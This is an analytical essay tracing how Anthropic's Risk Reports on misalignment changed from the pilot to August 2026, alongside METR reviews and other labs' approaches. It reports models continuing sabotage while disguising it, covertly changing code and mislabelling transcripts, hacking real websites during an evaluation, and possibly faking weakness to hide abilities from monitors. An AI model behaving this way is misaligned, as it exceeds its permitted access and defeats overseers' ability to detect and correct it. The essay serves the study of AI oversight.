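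Anthropic's Risk Report of 14 August covers Mythos 5 and an unreleased model called Model 2. The blogger Zvi goes through the report claim by claim in *Anthropic Risk Report*, and Axios gives the company's reason for the new rating in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

| Version and main model | Main claims | Rating | Stated reason for change |
|---|---|---|---|
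| October 2025, Opus 4 | The model is unreliable at highly complex tasks, can't reliably cover its tracks on them, and is unlikely to have stable dangerous goals | Very low, but not completely negligible | First version |
| February 2026, Opus 4.6 | (1) Current training is relatively unlikely to produce dangerous coherent goals. (2) The alignment assessment found no evidence of them. (3) The model is very unlikely to be able to hide them from the assessment. (4) Limits on hidden reasoning and long-term planning make ambitious harm very difficult under existing safeguards | Very low but not negligible | Rating unchanged |
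| April 2026, Mythos Preview | The model is unlikely to attempt serious harm, and monitoring and security limit the chance that an attempt would succeed | Very low, but higher than for previous models | A much more capable model that works with more autonomy |
| August 2026, Mythos 5 and Model 2 | Eight claims, of which the first is that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities | Low | Cybersecurity incidents and greater uncertainty |

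The ratings have no probabilities because the pilot's team could not agree on a precise estimate, so outsiders can't tell how large the step from "very low" to "low" is. In June, the summary of the Mythos 5 system card mistakenly gave the alignment risk as "low" until Anthropic corrected it to "very low" to match the body of the document. Seven weeks later, the rating had become "low".

### What Anthropic kept, weakened and dropped

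In all four versions, Anthropic holds that its current models probably have no dangerous goals that they pursue consistently across situations, but its reasons for believing this have changed a good deal.

The pilot's first claim did not last. Opus 4 often made clear errors on tasks that needed more than tens of minutes of autonomous work, so a long secret plan would probably have gone wrong. By February, Anthropic was describing Opus 4.6 as highly capable, though not fully reliable, at many tasks that take a specialist hours. In April, it described such tasks as taking "hours or days" when writing about Mythos Preview. Anthropic could no longer rely on its models being generally incompetent, and it relied more on the narrower claim that they can't do serious harm without leaving signs. The third and fourth claims it made in February depended on this narrower claim. April's update had a section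 on the relevant abilities, such as keeping secrets and *opaque reasoning*, which is reasoning that doesn't appear in the text a model writes. In August, Anthropic moved the claim to the front of its argument.

In April, Anthropic openly gave less weight to its argument from *continuity*, though it still counted it as some evidence. The argument is that people had used earlier Claude models widely, including for fairly high-stakes work, and would probably have noticed if one had been pursuing dangerous goals. Nobody did, and the new model came from similar training, so it probably lacks such goals too. Anthropic had written in February that this reasoning works only if people have experience of using a similarly trained model, that model isn't dramatically less capable than the new one, and its use has produced no significant early warning signs. The second condition was less clearly met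 for Mythos Preview, which was further ahead of Opus 4.6 than earlier models had been of their predecessors.

Anthropic also gave less weight to evidence from model organisms. It had found that small changes to its normal training did not readily produce subtle or coherent misalignment, but its researchers had used models no more capable than Sonnet 4. The company wrote that this significantly limited its confidence about Mythos Preview.

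Anthropic narrowed one claim within three days. On 7 April, it said it needed faster progress on safeguards to keep risks low and had "an achievable path" to doing so. On 10 April, it limited the claim to the kinds of misalignment it had already identified in Mythos Preview, for which it saw a path to significant improvement.

The structure of the argument changed as well. In April, Anthropic separated the chance that a model attempts something harmful from the chance that the attempt succeeds. In August it divided misalignment into three groups: known forms, unknown forms that appear across a wide range of situations (*pervasive*), and unknown forms that appear only in particular contexts. For each group,

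risk = probability that it occurs × expected harm if it occurs × share of that harm that nobody prevents.

Zvi calls this an accounting identity, true by definition but of doubtful use because nobody can measure its terms. It does help show where people disagree, though. Anthropic considers unknown pervasive misalignment very unlikely and thinks its safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent the harm if such misalignment exists. Zvi disagrees with the second judgement, because misalignment that is both pervasive and unknown must already have escaped detection. He has a point, since anyone estimating the last factor has to assume that the checks have already failed once, which makes evidence that they usually work less relevant.

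The number of routes to harm also changed, from nine in the pilot to eight in February, six in April and eight in August. After the pilot, Anthropic dropped the route in which a model harms its developer by leaking company secrets. Anthropic had been least able to rule that one out, though it also considered it the furthest from a catastrophe. The April version left out two routes through outside organisations because Mythos Preview was not generally available, and the August version restored them. The February version included innocent mistakes in high-stakes situations in the threat, but the April and August versions excluded honest mistakes. Zvi thinks the exclusion is unwise. He points to the events at OpenAI that led up to its agents' attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Most of the harm in those events was incidental to what the agents were trying to do.

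The ratings therefore don't measure quite the same thing. Anthropic could apply the August argument to Opus 4.6, much as METR remeasured old models on new tasks. If Opus 4.6 were also rated "low", the rise would be due partly to the new method and partly to the new models.

### Why finding nothing depends on the first claim

Much of Anthropic's evidence is that its assessments and monitoring found no sign of dangerous coherent goals, and that users of earlier models reported none. This is reassuring only if a misaligned model would probably have revealed its misalignment. *Covert capabilities* are the abilities a model would need to hide it by deliberately evading or undermining oversight.

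A misaligned model with strong covert capabilities would create a blind spot like the one the invented audits shared. If it could hide from every check, its record would look as clean as a safe model's, no matter how many checks the company added. According to Zvi, Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if its first claim were false.

The obvious way to support the first claim is to ask models to misbehave secretly and see whether they can. In one of the pilot's tests, Opus 4 had to complete an ordinary task and a harmful side task without a monitor noticing the side task. When it could reason at length before acting, it was completely unable to avoid mentioning the side task. The August evidence similarly shows that models did poorly at reasoning opaquely, keeping things out of their written reasoning and disguising their actions.

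But a model that could hide its intentions might also hide how good it is at hiding them. Anthropic replied in the pilot that it had trained Opus 4 hard to perform well, and that people trusted the model with less because it seemed unreliable, so faking unreliability would have been a poor strategy. Opus 4 also fitted a gradual trend of improvement. If it had been faking its weakness, models would have had to go quickly from being truly unreliable to being highly reliable and both able and inclined to hide it.

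This is a good argument for Opus 4, but it assumes no large jump in ability between one model and the next. The jump to Mythos Preview therefore weakened both the case against hidden abilities and the inference from earlier models' good behaviour. The pilot's team also had low confidence that it had drawn out Opus 4's best performance, and thought that better prompting might noticeably improve it.

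Outside tests suggest that newer models do try to conceal their actions in some settings. The Institute for Security and Technology, in *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, describes tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which Mythos Preview did not begin sabotage on its own. When the testers gave it a record of work in which sabotage was already under way, it continued the sabotage at twice the rate of its predecessors and often tried to disguise what it was doing. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues report simulations in which leading models covertly changed code and mislabelled transcripts to influence later results.

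These results are compatible with Anthropic's first claim, since the researchers caught the models. The models showed some willingness to act covertly but not much skill at it. However, researchers can report only the concealment they detect, so such cases can't show how many attempts succeeded.

A clean record can also be weak evidence if nobody has looked for problems, even when no model is able to hide them. Zvi objects that in one of Anthropic's evaluations, models had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. The company noticed only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review old records. Nothing suggests that the models needed to hide what they did. Zvi also lists one of the problems Anthropic disclosed in August, in which unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources ran without monitoring.

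By contrast, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, thinks the assessments aren't yet critical, because models at the level of Mythos seem unlikely to cause a catastrophe even before considering the results. If so, a faulty assessment would do little damage for now. This argument supports using Mythos Preview, but it doesn't make the assessment any better, and it will weaken as models become more capable.

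### What interpretability contributed

Interpretability has been supporting evidence throughout. In the pilot, Anthropic wrote that it would have hoped to rely somewhat more on evidence from inside the model to rule out faked weakness if it had not already deployed models with broadly similar designs, training and scale. This is sensible, because as experience with earlier models becomes a poorer guide, the company needs evidence that doesn't depend on them.

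In February, Anthropic listed interpretability among the sources for its assessment of Opus 4.6. It also placed a section called "Exploratory interpretability investigations" under the claim that the model could not undermine that assessment. So interpretability served partly as a check on behavioural tests. Anthropic also said that a "limited amount" of interpretability work gave further reassurance that earlier models had not concealed their goals for months.

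The April update repeats that sentence almost word for word, although its argument from continuity had weakened. Its table of contents no longer has a separate heading for interpretability, but this doesn't show that interpretability mattered less, because evidence from inside the model may still have entered through the alignment assessment. Under the pilot's rule, interpretability should have mattered more, and the update would have been easier to judge if Anthropic had said how much more.

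In August, Anthropic brought interpretability into its definition of misalignment. As Zvi quotes the definition, a computation is misaligned if it could plausibly influence the model's output and a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or inconsistent with the principles Anthropic has written for the model. Full understanding might come from "powerful interpretability tools that may not currently exist". A model could therefore count as misaligned even if its answers looked harmless. The definition suits the danger well, but present methods can't reliably detect such computations, so in practice Anthropic has to infer the absence of misalignment largely from behaviour and written reasoning.

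Grading a model's written reasoning during training may teach the model to leave out whatever scores badly, and the claim about covert capabilities depends on models not doing this. In the pilot, Anthropic admitted that its training had probably discouraged Opus 4 from revealing harmful information in its reasoning. It said it had moved away from this practice in newer models, partly so that it could rely more on their written reasoning. Zvi's list of the problems disclosed in August includes training that exposed written reasoning to grading "quite a lot".

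### Conditions stated in advance

If a developer says in advance what would change its mind, bad news is harder to explain away later. The April update has a section on observations that could change the assessment. Throughout the earlier versions, Anthropic also stated what particular steps of the argument depended on. The table compares several of these statements with later events.

| Stated beforehand | What happened | What Anthropic did |
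|---|---|---|
| Pilot: the argument covers later models only if their abilities and risks are similar | Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 did not meet the conditions | Excluded both from the pilot's conclusion |
| Pilot: substantially weakening any one support could increase risk substantially | Continuity became weaker by April | Kept "very low" but added "higher than for previous models" |
| February: continuity needs a predecessor that isn't dramatically less capable | Mythos Preview was unusually far ahead of Opus 4.6 | Gave continuity less weight |
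| February: tests of automated research may saturate, so new methods are needed | By August, the most concrete tests no longer registered improvement | Reported less confidence |
| April: the standard of rigour behind recent errors would not be enough for more capable models | Anthropic found that models had hacked real websites during an evaluation | Raised the rating to "low" and cited cybersecurity incidents |

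Anthropic's reasoning mostly changed in the way the company had said it should. But none of these statements specifies which rating should follow if a condition fails. According to Zvi, the August claims still implied that the main risk was "very low", and Anthropic chose "low" out of caution because its uncertainty had increased. This suggests that Anthropic made a judgement about the higher rating at the time, rather than applying a rule it had set in advance.

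Raising the rating was probably a good judgement. A company that has just discovered serious incidents it had overlooked has reason to trust its own argument less, even if no single claim in the argument has become false. But Anthropic had enough discretion that it could equally have kept the old rating and described the incidents as minor. A rule made in advance would have limited that discretion. For example, Anthropic could say that if it finds a serious incident that its monitoring missed for more than a month, it will raise the rating by one step until outsiders have reviewed the monitoring.

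Zvi doubts that companies keep such rules. He expects Anthropic to change a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and to treat an obviously dangerous model as if it had crossed the threshold. He would prefer the company to honour its thresholds even when a particular crossing seems not to matter.

Anthropic's policy contained one clear condition about timing. When a model is significantly more capable than those in the latest Risk Report, the company has to publish a discussion of how the new model affects the analysis. *Anthropic did not publish a "risk discussion" of Mythos when required* argues that the company missed this deadline, because launch partners seem to have had Mythos Preview well before the update of 7 April. This argument depends on inferences about when the partners got access. In May, Anthropic revised its rules for updates on individual models.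 Outsiders could at least attempt to check whether the company met the timing condition, because it specified an event and an action, but they can't check the choice between "very low" and "low" in the same way.

*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the blog ai.rud.is, says that in August Anthropic also revised its view of the risk from known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, after it discovered that one of its safeguards had had a gap for eleven months. The earlier rating had rested on a false belief about the safeguard, so the company had to correct its account of past risk as well as present risk.

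### METR's reviews

METR, the organisation that measures time horizons, has reviewed two of these documents. It and an internal team at Anthropic both reviewed the pilot, with access to unpublished evidence. Both reviewers endorsed the "very low" rating but doubted some of the arguments and evidence. Bowman and colleagues largely agreed with the reviews. They wrote that the exercise had led them to revise their threat models substantially and had supported changes in training to make models' written reasoning more faithful and easier to monitor.

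METR's second review, published in May 2026, was more critical. *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its February claim that its models posed a very low risk of catastrophe by automating research. It also found fault with the survey evidence. The risk may still have been very low, but Anthropic had given readers too little reason to accept that rating.

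In response, Anthropic planned changes to the section. METR (2026) published two versions of its review, one of the section as METR first received it and one that anticipated the changes. It expected the public report to include them. The second version still contains the verdict that the support was inadequate. METR recommended reading the first version, which records Anthropic's original argument.

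By August, Anthropic was less confident about automated research than in earlier reports because its most concrete tests could no longer capture improvements, according to company statements quoted by Axios. The post on ai.rud.is says the rating was unchanged at "low", although February's table had said "very low". The August position is closer to what the evidence could support, whether or not METR's criticism contributed to the change.

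Outside review has not become routine. Since April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a formal role in Anthropic's governance, has had the power to request an external review of a Risk Report. Zvi notes that it had not done so for the August report, which did include a review by Claude. Claude's review may find real errors, but it can't replace METR's, because Anthropic trained Claude and Claude's reliability is one of the things readers need to establish.

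### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI has also changed its safety reasoning in response to new results, including the finding that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor. According to Axios, OpenAI was slowing Astra's release in August because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. It thus put the burden of proof on showing that the model was safe, acting before it had shown that the dangerous capabilities existed. That decision concerned what the model could do, whereas Anthropic's argument is mainly about what a model might try to do.

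Google DeepMind based its published risk argument about Gemini 2.5 on the model's limited abilities. Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* finds no substantive analysis of loss of control in the system card for the later Gemini 3.1, though the company acknowledges some related concerns there. If a company doesn't restate its argument for a new model, outsiders can't tell which old claims it still relies on.

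The same post criticizes companies for ignoring the possibility that misalignment could spread between copies of a model while people are using it, for example through a shared memory, though it exempts Anthropic's report on Mythos. Such spreading would undermine any argument that rests on testing a model before release, because the model would become misaligned after the tests.
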